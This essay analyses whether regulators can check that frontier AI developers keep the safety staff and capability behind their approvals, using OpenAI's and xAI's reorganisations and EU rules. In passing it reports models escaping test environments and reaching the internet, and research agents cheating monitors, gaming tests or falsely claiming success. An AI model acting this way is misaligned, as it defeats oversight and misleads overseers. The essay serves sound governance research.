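# Verifying that AI developers keep the safety staff and capability on which their approval rested

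## What an approval assumes about a developer's safety staff

Frontier AI developers train general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable level. They employ people to find, reduce and monitor the serious risks of those models, and to respond when something goes wrong. Many proposals for regulating these companies would have an outside official review the evidence and give or refuse permission before a large training run starts or a model goes on sale. That permission may then stay in force for years, while people resign, budgets change and teams merge. Regulators in older hazardous industries, such as nuclear power, check from time to time whether an operator still has the safety organisation it had when they gave approval. Whether anyone could do the same for a frontier AI developer is an open question, and a dispute about one company in August 2026 illustrates how little an outsider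 can see.

### The dispute over OpenAI's Preparedness team

In the middle of that month, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The team assessed whether OpenAI's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. Weeks earlier, OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) relayed the newspaper's account that responsibility for areas such as biological risk and cyberattack had passed to senior staff in existing teams.

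"We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," an OpenAI spokesperson told several outlets, including ETV Bharat (*OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team*, 2026). The spokesperson said the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risk and for AI self-improvement, all of whom reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. In *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), Engadget apologised for its first version and wrote that the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro no longer headed preparedness. Constantin, by contrast, kept the original article up, with a note that the arrangement described by the Financial Times was not in dispute and that the newspaper had not withdrawn its report.

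Both sides described much the same arrangement but disagreed over whether to call it a team. Engadget had written of "staff cuts", while Constantin wrote that nobody appeared to have lost a job. Neither gave the headcount before and after, which a regulator would want to know. Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli*, an Italian summary of the newspaper's report, says that Scandinaro had arrived from Anthropic, a rival developer, in February and was staying on to work on AI that improves itself. That could mean that OpenAI had lost the one person who looked across all the risks, or that it had put a good specialist where the danger was growing fastest. Constantin took the gloomier view that no single team now had an overview of all the risks. That worry is reasonable, though specialists who sit beside the engineers may get safeguards built sooner.

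The three subjects in the denial match the three "Tracked Categories" in OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy for handling severe risks. The spokesperson mentioned no leader for the framework's "Research Categories", such as sandbagging (a model that underperforms on purpose) and the undermining of safeguards, though these may have had one. An official with the right to ask could have found out with a phone call. Everybody else knew that the organisation chart had changed but could not tell whether OpenAI had become better or worse at catching a dangerous model.

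### Approval, safety case, staff and capability

Approval here means any official permission that an operator needs before an activity and can lose afterwards, such as a licence, a certificate, a charter or a clearance to release a model. Bills that would create a licence for frontier AI exist, but the nearest thing in use is a clearance that a developer gives itself. Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI may not deploy a system of "High" capability until it has safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm. No official signs that off, so it is not an approval in this sense, but it also requires evidence before permission.

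The evidence increasingly takes the form of a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A developer starts from a top claim, such as "this model is safe enough to offer to the public", breaks it into smaller claims, and supports each with evidence.

Safety staff are the people whose work is to find, reduce, monitor or respond to serious risks from the developer's models, whatever their job title. A biologist on a product team who tests whether a model would help someone grow a pathogen counts, even after a reorganisation drops the word "preparedness" from team names. Safety capability is what those people can achieve with their numbers, skill, computing power, access, tools and authority. An approval rests on that capability, whereas the August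 dispute was about how OpenAI had arranged its staff.

That dependence can be explicit. The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a beta, named the Preparedness team as responsible for researching, evaluating, monitoring and forecasting risks, and for reporting regularly to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal body. Anyone who relied on that document was therefore relying on that team to keep doing this work.

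### One claim taken apart

Suppose a developer writes in its safety case, "Our staff review every alert about dangerous use within an hour." For this to be true at three on a Sunday morning, enough staff must be working at that hour to review the alerts that come in. They must be trained, against some standard, to tell a toxicology student from a poisoner. They also need access to the conversation and the account's history, and the authority to suspend the account without first getting a manager's approval.

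Losing even one reviewer per shift can make a claim to have "enough" reviewers false. Suppose that an average of twelve alerts arrive each hour, at random moments, and that each takes a reviewer twenty minutes on average. That is four hours of work every hour. By the standard queueing formula that call centres use, five reviewers on shift would start on about 97% of alerts within an hour. Four reviewers could keep up only if they were never idle. Because alerts arrive unevenly, the four will sometimes be idle and can never make up the lost time, so the backlog grows without limit and the claim becomes false. Keeping five reviewers on shift round the clock takes 840 hours a week, or about 24 people if each works 35 hours after leave, illness and training. The claim can also fail without any of them resigning, for example if use of the model doubles and the team stays the same size.

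Real commitments have the same structure. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on the day of the Preparedness denial, describes how the company now monitors its models during training and testing. The most serious alerts page the safety, security and research teams. If those people cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This expectation assumes that all three teams have someone on call, that these people can reach a firm judgement in half an hour, and that they will stop an expensive run on a suspicion.

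OpenAI has since made part of this automatic. Under guidelines from late September, a training run pauses by itself if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, according to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, published on a Chinese financial news site. This is an improvement, because training no longer continues when nobody is there to respond. It doesn't help when a tired or inexperienced person acknowledges the alert but misreads it. By November the company also had a "control room" that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of a stop order, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, but the wait before someone gives that order may be much longer.

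### What can decay after approval

The hypothetical claim can become false if the safety staff shrinks or loses competence, resources or authority. Any one of these losses can occur without the others.

A safety team can lose competence without shrinking, as when a less experienced reviewer replaces one who leaves. Its skills can also become outdated even if nobody leaves. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI's September guidelines recommended that developers track whether models recognise that they are being tested. Someone who learned the job by testing simple chatbots may never have had to look for that.

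Resources are money, computing power and access to models and data. The best-known case is Superalignment, a team that OpenAI set up in July 2023 to work out how to control future systems more intelligent than people. OpenAI publicly promised the team 20% of the computing power the company then had, but disbanded it within a year. Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Fortune (2024) that it never received the computing power. If these unnamed sources were right, an outsider who counted the team's members would have found nothing wrong for most of that year. The new monitoring has a similar weak point. OpenAI estimates that it uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covers. A manager short of chips could save much of that by monitoring only a sample of the activity, without cutting any reviewers.

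Authority is the hardest to observe, since it can disappear without any change of staff or budget. 卜 reports that under the September guidelines the senior people who review a safety case include the head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and that each can veto the run. The value of the safety veto depends on whom its holder reports to. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that in July OpenAI had merged safety and research under a new vice-president as its previous head of safety left. If a head of safety reports to an executive who must also deliver the research, vetoing that executive's own project takes some courage, which a regulator can't verify from documents. Even insiders can lose sight of who is responsible for what. A former OpenAI employee told the newsletter Obsolete in 2025 that they "could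 never really tell what we had promised", or who was working on it. That is one person's experience, but a regulator would start with less information than an employee has.

A safety team needs enough people, training and authority for its workload, and strength in one of these does little to make up for a severe lack of another. Twenty-four well-trained reviewers can't protect anyone if they aren't allowed to suspend accounts, and one reviewer with unlimited powers can't handle four thousand alerts.

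### Why a test of the model does not reveal the decay

An evaluator tests a model by giving it questions or tasks, with its automatic filters on or off, and recording what it does. The result depends on the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), the filters and the evaluator's skill. If the developer dismissed its whole review team and the evaluator ran the test again, the score would be the same.

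An evaluator could also set off an alert on purpose and time the response. This tests staff directly, but only those on shift that day, and before an approval the developer usually knows when the test will happen. The result is therefore closer to the organisation's best response than to its response on an ordinary Sunday.

Safeguards also need repair, and a test on approval day cannot measure who will be there to do it. In August OpenAI said it had started to put in place new network controls, designed so that a single breach would not be enough to let a model reach the internet. On 20 September a model in training gained limited internet access through a mistake it found in the configuration of DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses. IT之家 reports that OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. An official who approved the design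 in August would have approved something that needed skilled repair within about a month.

An approval will still depend on safety staff if machines take over most of the monitoring, because somebody has to check that the automatic monitor works and pay for the computing power it runs on. OpenAI expects models to drive most security work soon. If that happens, the number of staff will be a poorer guide to safety than it is today. The approval would then depend on fewer people, and losing any one of them would matter more.

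### What the proposals take for granted

Markus Anderljung and colleagues made an early and much-cited case for regulation in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). They argued that dangerous capabilities can appear in a model unexpectedly, that a model in public use is hard to protect against misuse, and that capabilities spread quickly once they are out. If so, penalties after the harm come too late. They proposed safety standards, registration and reporting duties, and some means of enforcement, with licences as one option for the riskiest activities. They acknowledged that such rules could slow innovation. Their initial list of standards included risk assessment before release and monitoring afterwards. Monitoring lasts as long as the model is in use, so a licence on these terms assumes that the developer will keep a team able to do it for that long.

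Cole Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes that a developer should need one approval to begin a very large training run and another to deploy the resulting model. The proposal follows US regulation of medicines and aircraft, and approval would be based mainly on experiments with the product. That suits a pill, whose chemistry stays the same if the manufacturer's safety department shrinks. An AI model's weights stay the same too, but its safety also depends on staff who maintain filters, review alerts and make repairs every week. Although Salvador wanted scrutiny to continue after deployment, experiments on the product are a poor way to find out whether anyone is still doing this work.

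Marie Buhl and colleagues argued the same year, in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, that developers should be responsible for explaining why their systems are safe enough. A safety case can cover staff more fully, because a developer can include a claim about its reviewers and support it with evidence. Such evidence goes out of date faster than evidence about model weights, so the case holds only if somebody revises it when the organisation changes. For this reason, nuclear operators keep a staffing baseline, a written record of the posts that safety requires.

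OpenAI made a similar argument about itself in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026. It wrote that structured safety documentation should be required before anyone continues a frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. Ideally the documents would amount to safety cases, which OpenAI called "an aspirational north star" and admitted would be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines cover only this kind of training, not deployment, as The Indian Express points out. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, OpenAI reported that it had introduced safety cases and that a model must pass a safety review before each new stage.

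The September guidelines assume a good deal of organisation. Someone outside the group that wrote the case must look for flaws in its argument and write a dissenting report, which the training team must answer. Auditors must have enough access to the developer to verify the case's contents. The developer must also have a plan to pause every affected run if a new problem threatens to invalidate the case. The example given is a new security vulnerability. The resignation of half the people who answer the alerts could also invalidate the case, but it is not mentioned there as a reason to pause.

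OpenAI's proposals for public rules have the same gap. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, called on the company's behalf for mandatory, capability-based national safety regulation in the United States. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) describes a further proposal by the chief executive, Sam Altman, and the president, Greg Brockman, that developers prove their safeguards are adequate each time their models are about to pass a set level of capability. They left open who would enforce this and what part governments would play. Under either plan, a stronger model triggers a new check, so a developer could keep the same model in service for a year and lose half its reviewers without crossing a threshold.

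## How frontier AI developers differ from other licensed operators

Regulators would have to adapt the staffing checks they use on nuclear plants, banks and airlines before applying them to frontier AI developers. Most of the differences between AI developers and these operators make staffing harder to check, though a few make it easier.

### No accepted number of staff

A US company running a single conventional reactor must have at least four individually licensed people on site every shift: two senior operators and two operators. A large US airliner needs at least two pilots and roughly one flight attendant for every 50 seats. An inspector can check compliance with these rules by looking at a roster and counting people.

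Such minimums are possible because the work is known in advance. Engineers can list the alarms that would sound in a reactor accident and the actions that must follow, then time a crew performing those actions in a simulator. If three people take too long, the rule has to require four.

Nobody can do this for an alignment team, which tries to make a model behave as its developer intends. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, explains why. Researchers can't safely release a powerful model where it could do serious harm and wait to see whether it misbehaves. They have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests, and then judge what the results imply about how the model would behave there. That judgement has no clear criterion of success, and people often get it wrong in the same direction. A hundred researchers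 who share one bad assumption might therefore get it wrong when ten others get it right.

A regulator can calculate the workload for some safety work, such as reviewing alerts about dangerous use, and could set a minimum crew for it much as it does for a control room. For research, it could only compare the developer's current staffing with its past staffing. If a developer had 40 alignment researchers when it was approved and has 30 now, the regulator knows that the team is a quarter smaller but not whether it is too small.

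Banks are the closer comparison. US bank supervisors mostly judge whether a bank has a sound process for finding and managing its risks, and let the bank decide how many risk managers it needs. This gives the bank more room to argue than a control-room staffing rule would. But supervisors and banks share some measures of risk, such as value at risk (an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose on a bad day), while no measure of alignment is as widely accepted.

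### When safety is everyone's job

A count also requires the inspector to know who the safety staff are. At xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, people disagreed in February 2026 about whether there were any. *X-odus* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company had lost two co-founders and at least six other researchers within a few weeks. One of those co-founders, Jimmy Ba, had led both research and safety. Norman Mu, who had led a safety team there, left at about the same time. In his farewell post, he credited the team with xAI's first risk management framework and its first model cards, which describe a model's abilities and risks.

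Musk replied on X that "everyone's job is safety", according to MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange that also publishes news. He said his car and rocket companies, Tesla and SpaceX, make safe products without a big independent safety department, and he dismissed such departments as powerless and meant to calm outsiders. He has a point, because a safety department that nobody listens to does very little good, and the engineer who wrote the code can often fix a fault before a reviewer notices it. People also accept that airline pilots do product and safety work at the same time.

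Former employees gave a different account. "There is zero safety whatsoever in the company," one told The Verge, as quoted in The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*. This person said that Musk saw safety measures as censorship and pushed to make Grok, xAI's model, less restricted. Futurism's *Safety Last* quotes a former employee who called safety a "dead org at xAI". Both articles draw on the same Verge interviews with a few unnamed former employees, so they amount to one report. The Decoder adds that Grok had generated sexualised images of children. That is good evidence that its safeguards were poor, but a company with a large safety department could have failed in the same way.

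If everyone at xAI does safety work, there will be evidence of it. A regulator could ask who tested each of the last ten changes to Grok for dangerous behaviour, how long the tests took, and whether anyone had ever delayed a launch because of the results. It could also ask who had revised the risk management framework since Mu left. If the records showed forty engineers each spending a day a week on tests that had stopped two launches, Musk would be right and the missing department wouldn't matter much, but the former employees would be right if nobody could name a tester.

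A court may see some of this evidence before a regulator does. Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) covers a lawsuit by Devin Kim, an engineer who says he repeatedly complained to his supervisors about safety. He alleges that xAI fired him in September 2025, before a safety presentation he was due to give its leaders. These are allegations, but a regulator would want to read documents like the complaints, the slides and the replies.

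Musk's own example also suggests a solution. SpaceX needs a federal licence to launch rockets, and the launch rules require an operator to designate a safety official who can examine every part of the licensed activity and has direct access to the mission director. US airlines must likewise have a director of safety. In both industries, one named person is responsible for safety, even though everyone shares that responsibility. A regulator could ask the same of an AI developer without requiring it to set up a safety department.

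### Teams that change within months

Naming a person helps only if the regulator is told when that person leaves. A description of a safety organisation can quickly go out of date, as OpenAI's recent history shows (The Next Web, *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*, 2026; Axios, *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh*, 2026).

| Date | Change at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| 2023 | Sets up the Superalignment team and promises it 20% of the company's computing power |
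| May 2024 | Dissolves Superalignment after both its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, leave |
| October 2024 | Closes the AGI Readiness team when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigns |
| February 2026 | Closes the Mission Alignment team after 16 months; its leader, Joshua Achiam, becomes "chief futurist" |
| July 2026 | Puts safety teams under a new vice-president of research and safety; Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems, is leaving; Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, leaves |
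| By mid-August 2026 | Achiam and the head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, have left |

Between May 2024 and July 2026, OpenAI closed three safety teams and moved the others under a research executive. These four reorganisations in 26 months average nearly two a year, not counting the August dispute over the Preparedness team. An annual inspector would usually find that at least one team on the previous year's chart had closed or moved, and would have to work out who had taken over its tasks.

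Senior posts changed hands just as often. Heidecke had taken over safety systems from Lilian Weng only in 2024, and his successor began as an interim head. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, who ran preparedness before Dylan Scandinaro, left the post in 2025 to become an intern on a healthcare team. Agarwal had chaired the Safety Advisory Group in 2025, when OpenAI put all its safety governance under that body. US airlines must notify the Federal Aviation Administration within ten days of a change or vacancy in any of five senior posts, including the director of safety. Under a similar rule, OpenAI would have had to notify a regulator when Heidecke and Agarwal left, so the regulator would not have had to rely on press reports.

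It would not have told the regulator whether they mattered. One source told Axios that the wider executive departures, which included commercial chiefs, were a long-overdue removal of underperforming leaders. OpenAI's chief research officer defended the July merger by saying that safety staff would get an earlier and more direct say in decisions about models and launches. But Leike wrote when he left in 2024 that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". When Fortune covered the departures of safety researchers that August, a spokesperson responded that OpenAI was "proud of our track record". A regulator couldn't do much with either statement, because it would need to know which tasks the departed people had done and who was doing them now.

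The Superalignment promise was more precise, but the public has little evidence of whether OpenAI kept it beyond what unnamed sources told Fortune. Even a developer that kept the promise exactly could have left the team with a small share of its computing power. If a company's computing power triples every year, 20% of the original amount is about 2% of the total two years later. An approval that relied on such a pledge would have to state what the percentage referred to, and somebody would need a record of how much computing power the team received.

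Most of the departures in this history are from OpenAI, partly because journalists follow the company closely. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported in February that safety researchers at both OpenAI and Anthropic had quit publicly within a week, warning about the risks. An inspector has more reason to visit when a resignation comes with a warning. But people can also leave quietly, and a more private developer may lose just as many.

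### When AI does part of the safety work

Airliners once carried a flight engineer, who watched the engines and the fuel. As computers took over that work, manufacturers designed aircraft for two pilots, and regulators accepted the smaller crew after examining the workload on each type. AI developers may be starting to replace some safety researchers in a similar way, but no regulator examines the workload of those who remain.

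The most direct evidence comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), an Anthropic study published in August. The study covered ten known faults of AI models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safeguards). For each fault, five AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method and wrote it up. Once an automated monitor had approved the code, the agent trained a small open model for about half an hour on a single graphics processor. A separate program scored the result, and the agents read one another's scores and tried again.

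The score measured how much of the remaining problem a method had removed. For each benchmark, or standard set of tests, it was

(score after training − score before) ÷ (perfect score − score before).

A method that raised a model from 40% to 70% had therefore closed half the gap to 100%. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of three to five such fractions. If an agent closed three quarters of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third, its ordinary average would be one half but its geometric mean would be zero, so it gained nothing by neglecting a hard test. The scoring program also disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions. One benchmark for each fault stayed hidden from the agents, to show whether improvements carried over to tests they had not practised on.

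For all ten faults, the agents' top method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark, and their methods still helped on models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues also paid 28 human researchers, who had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The researchers submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

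The contest was hardly fair, because the humans could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, some of which will have been lucky. Chen and colleagues point out both problems and decline to call it a direct comparison. The more informative result may be that the agents did about equally well in 30 runs that started from a human idea and 30 that did not.

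The agents were also cheap, at about $4 an hour each in model usage, compared with $150 an hour for the human researchers. Five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost about $960, excluding graphics processors, while one researcher working for eight hours would cost $1,200. In another trial, an agent running on a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, worked for about 60 hours on an early version of Opus 4.8. After this work, the early version scored 65% on an audit of the ten faults, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training.

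A smaller safety team probably doesn't mean less capability to repair known faults that have good tests. A developer could halve the group that does this work and still get more done. But people had chosen the ten faults and the rules, and the agents needed benchmarks to aim at. Chen and colleagues admit that the agents can't work on a fault nobody has measured. A developer that dismissed the people who look for new faults would lose a capability that these agents have not been shown to replace, and headcount alone would not distinguish that loss from an equal cut to the repair group.

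The agents also need monitoring. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most of the cheats resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of getting a higher score by chance, but a few disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. None of the methods reported in the study came from cheating. However, the monitor confirmed each case with Opus 4.8, the same model that the agents ran on, so it may have the same blind spots.

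Bowkis and colleagues generalize this worry. AI researchers that share weights and training data will tend to make the same mistakes, so a thousand experiments that agree may be much weaker evidence than they seem. Training also rewards work that looks right to human reviewers, so the remaining errors are the ones reviewers are worst at spotting. A developer could end up with a persuasive but wrong safety assessment even if no agent intended to deceive anyone. Bowkis and colleagues argue for this rather than test it experimentally, but they do cite some measurements. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of cases.

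A regulator who hears that agents have replaced twenty researchers should ask the developer to demonstrate that the smaller staff can manage, as aviation authorities did for the two-pilot cockpit. At a minimum, the developer should be able to list the tasks that agents now do and the people who check the results. It would also help to know how often those people find mistakes, though finding none could mean either that the agents are excellent or that nobody is really checking.

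### A hazard that grows while the team stays the same

A US reactor licence states the maximum power at which the plant may run, and the operator needs an amendment to raise it. The reactor may be older in ten years, but it won't be much more powerful. An AI model can become more capable after approval even if its weights never change. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, note that the same model does better on many tasks when given more time to answer. Its abilities and risks also depend on the software the developer builds around it. A team may test a model on short answers in January, and by June the same model may be working all day with a web browser and money to spend.

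Safety work may also become slower. Chen and colleagues could try hundreds of methods because each took half an hour to train. They expect some harder faults to appear only when a model works on its own for days, so every experiment will take far longer. They fear alignment would then improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. Bowkis and colleagues add that a more capable model has more ways to misbehave, each of which somebody has to test for, and that its work is harder to check.

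Suppose a developer has 40 safety staff when it is approved, and the safety work each new model requires grows by half every year. After two years it would need 90 people to do the job equally well, unless automation had sufficiently reduced the work that people had to do. If it still had 40, it would pass any check that compared its staff with the approved number, so the regulator would have to compare them with the current workload. Bank regulators do something similar when they impose stricter requirements on banks that grow past certain sizes. An AI regulator would need to update its comparison often, because developers release new models every few months.

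### Few specialists, and rivals who want them

Hiring 50 more people may not be possible at any price. The human researchers in Anthropic's study counted as experienced because they had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year, 2.5 years on average, and had written a paper on one of the faults. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that frontier developers may employ stronger people, but a field in which 2.5 years counts as experienced is unlikely to have many spare experts.

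Developers also hire these staff from one another. Weng went from OpenAI to Thinking Machines, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer, Mira Murati, and Scandinaro went from Anthropic to OpenAI. Higher pay may not keep such people, since some can afford to start their own companies. According to The Decoder, several of those who left xAI were doing so with money from its merger with SpaceX. A regulator could not work out from individual cases in the news how many people leave in a normal year, so it would want that figure from each developer.

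When a licensed reactor operator resigns, another can take the shift, and the replacement's licence shows that they have met a known standard. No licence exists for people who look for deception in AI models, so the regulator would have to judge a replacement's ability some other way or take the developer's word for it. It could more easily ask how many people can do each critical task. If only one person can do a critical task, the developer's approval depends on that person staying.

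If the only person at one company who understands biological risk joins a competitor, the first company's safety case may fail as the competitor's improves. Neither company has much reason to report the move, but a regulator that oversaw both would at least see both the departure and the hire.

### What makes frontier developers easier to check

There are few frontier AI developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan put the number in the United States at five to ten. By comparison, the country has more than fifty nuclear power plants, and the Federal Reserve has kept its most intensive supervision for about eight banking groups. With so few developers, a regulator can give each one its own team of officials, who would learn what each group within the firm does and notice when one disappears from the organization chart.

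Frontier developers can also afford safety staff. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that a frontier system costs hundreds of millions or billions of dollars to produce. If each person cost $300,000 a year, the 24-person round-the-clock alert team described earlier would cost $7.2 million a year, less than 1% of a $1 billion research budget. A developer that lacks reviewers can't easily claim that it lacks the money to hire them, though it may truthfully say that it can't find the right people. Developers could also fund the regulator through fees, as banks often do.

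The third advantage is that most of the work leaves a digital record. Code reviews, test results and alerts carry names and times, so an inspector could see that a reviewer had closed 60 alerts in an hour, or that nobody had run a certain test since March. Financial firms forbid their staff to discuss business on private messaging services so that supervisors can read the conversations, and AI developers could adopt the same rule. Automated research leaves an even fuller record. In Anthropic's study, each agent had to write down its method before it saw any result, and the monitor could search every attempt, including the agent's written reasoning, whereas nuclear inspectors have no such account of what a control-room crew was thinking.

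Records still leave a lot out. A log can show that someone closed an alert in 40 seconds, but not whether the decision was right. Managers can also pressure a head of safety in conversations that nobody records. Even the records that exist would be far too long for officials to read in full, so they would depend on the developer, or on another AI model, to find the relevant parts.

### Regulating the company or the model

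Checking a safety team one model at a time seems odd if the team serves the whole company. Ball and Ramakrishnan, writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argue that frontier AI rules should apply to large developers as companies. Regulators of medicines can concentrate on the product, but bank supervisors watch the bank because a failure in its procedures can make a safe financial product risky overnight. Ball and Ramakrishnan think a widely used AI system is more like a financial product than a medicine.

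Ball and Ramakrishnan also think that rules based on models will keep failing to cover the right ones. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. That same month, OpenAI released o1 and a smaller version, o1-mini. The smaller model was almost certainly below the limit, yet it beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. A rule that applied only to models with proven dangerous abilities would be worse in one respect, because a developer could avoid it by not looking for those abilities. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest covering any company that spends more than a set amount, such as $1 billion a year, on developing general-purpose AI.

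The argument for regulating developers rather than individual models is strong when applied to checks on safety staff. One of its examples of a danger that model rules would miss is a developer that quietly abolishes an important internal safeguard, which is very close to losing a safety team after approval. Approving each model separately also makes it easy to count the same staff more than once. A developer with five models on the market could name the same 24 reviewers in five safety cases. Each case would look sound on its own, but an official who looked at the whole company would see 24 people doing the work of 120.

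Companies might try to avoid oversight by splitting up so that no part spends enough to be covered. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that bank regulators already treat firms under common control as one, and that with so few developers a split would be obvious. They take more seriously the objection that dangerous abilities may spread to cheaper models made by firms well behind the frontier. They reply that the leading developers would still need special oversight, since the newest risks would appear there first, but admit they have no very good answer for the rest. That gap matters here because small firms are likely to have the fewest safety staff. A company that spent $50 million a year and employed two safety staff could lose both without any regulator having a reason to ask.

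## What AI laws and bills let a regulator check

Among AI laws, the European Union's AI Act comes closest to a check on safety staff, through its procedure for approving a company's quality management system, meaning its written rules for designing, testing and monitoring a product. That procedure does not apply to frontier models. The rules that do cover frontier developers are looser, and most leave a developer to describe its own safety organisation. What a regulator could do under any of these rules depends on whether safety staff or their resources are a condition, who may check, what that person may see, and what the developer could lose.

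### Europe's approval of a quality system

The AI Act treats software that picks people out of a crowd by their faces as high-risk. A company that makes such software may need a certificate from a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has designated to assess products. Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, the company applies to a notified body of its choice and must describe its quality management system and the procedures that will keep that system adequate.

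The description must cover all thirteen aspects of a quality system listed in Article 17 of the Act, including resource management and an accountability framework that sets out what managers and other staff are responsible for. Article 17 sets no minimum number of staff, and a small company may do less than a large one. Still, the notified body approves a written account of who does what, which is the beginning of a staffing baseline.

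After approval, the company must maintain its quality management system and tell the notified body about any change it intends to make to it. If the company wanted to cut its testing group from twelve people to six, the body would have to examine the plan, decide whether the system would still satisfy Article 17 or needed reassessment, and give reasons. Operators of UK nuclear sites work under a similar condition.

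The company must also let the notified body into the premises where people design, develop and test the AI system, and give it all necessary information. The body carries out periodic audits to make sure that the company still applies the approved quality management system, and it may test the AI system again. An auditor who had read that twelve people tested the software could ask to meet them during a visit.

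A company could avoid much of this without breaking any rule. If its approved documents promised only "adequate testing staff", cutting that staff from twelve to six might not count as a change. Six resignations in a month would not be an intended change, so the notified body might learn of them only at its next audit. Annex VII sets no interval between audits, whereas EU law on medical devices requires one at least every 12 months.

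A company that neglects its quality system risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The notified body can also suspend or withdraw a certificate, but only if the product no longer meets the Act's technical requirements. A product may still meet those requirements, at least at first, after the company loses half its testers.

No frontier model needs this certificate. The procedure is mainly for biometric systems, and even their makers can usually avoid it by following official technical standards in full. For most other high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, companies assess themselves. The EU has also postponed these rules until December 2027, so nobody knows yet how well a notified body would judge an AI company's staff. But a legislature could copy most of the procedure for frontier developers. Even a developer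 that reorganised as often as OpenAI would send only about two notices a year, which a notified body could easily handle.

### The Code of Practice for general-purpose models

The EU has separate rules for frontier developers. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Article 55 requires the developer of such a model to test it, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model from theft, but contains nothing about staff. A voluntary Code of Practice gives the detail, and a developer can sign and follow it to show that it complies. The code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which covers these models and is available in an online copy from the Future of Life Institute, includes three measures about how a developer organises its safety work.

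Measure 8.1 requires clear responsibilities for risk at every level, from the board to the operational teams. It also describes an arrangement that a developer can adopt to be presumed compliant. In this arrangement, a board committee oversees risk management, and the executives who run research and products are responsible for the risks their work creates. At least one other executive, who must not also be responsible for research or products, supports and monitors their risk management. Another person, backed by internal auditors, assures the board that the arrangement is adequate.

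OpenAI has signed the Code, and in July 2026 it put its safety teams under a vice-president of research and safety. It may well have another executive who monitors risk, but if it doesn't, it can't rely on the presumption and would have to show some other way that it meets the measure. An official could find out by asking which executive monitors the risks and what else that person runs.

Measure 8.2 comes closest to a staffing condition for frontier developers. A signatory's board and senior executives must oversee the allocation of resources to everyone with a responsibility for risk. These resources, which include people, money, access to information, and computing power, must be appropriate for the risks. Had the Code applied to OpenAI in 2023, the board would have had to oversee how much computing power the Superalignment team received, but OpenAI could have provided less than the promised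 20% if it could defend the amount as appropriate. The Code's glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing and reducing systemic risk, which leaves a developer and an official much room to disagree about whether an amount is enough.

Measure 8.3, on risk culture, covers the authority of safety staff. Its examples of a healthy culture include giving risk assessors enough independence to reach unbiased conclusions, never retaliating against people who report risks to the authorities, and an anonymous survey in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns. If the developer had run that survey, an official might learn more about a safety team's power from two years of results than from the team's headcount.

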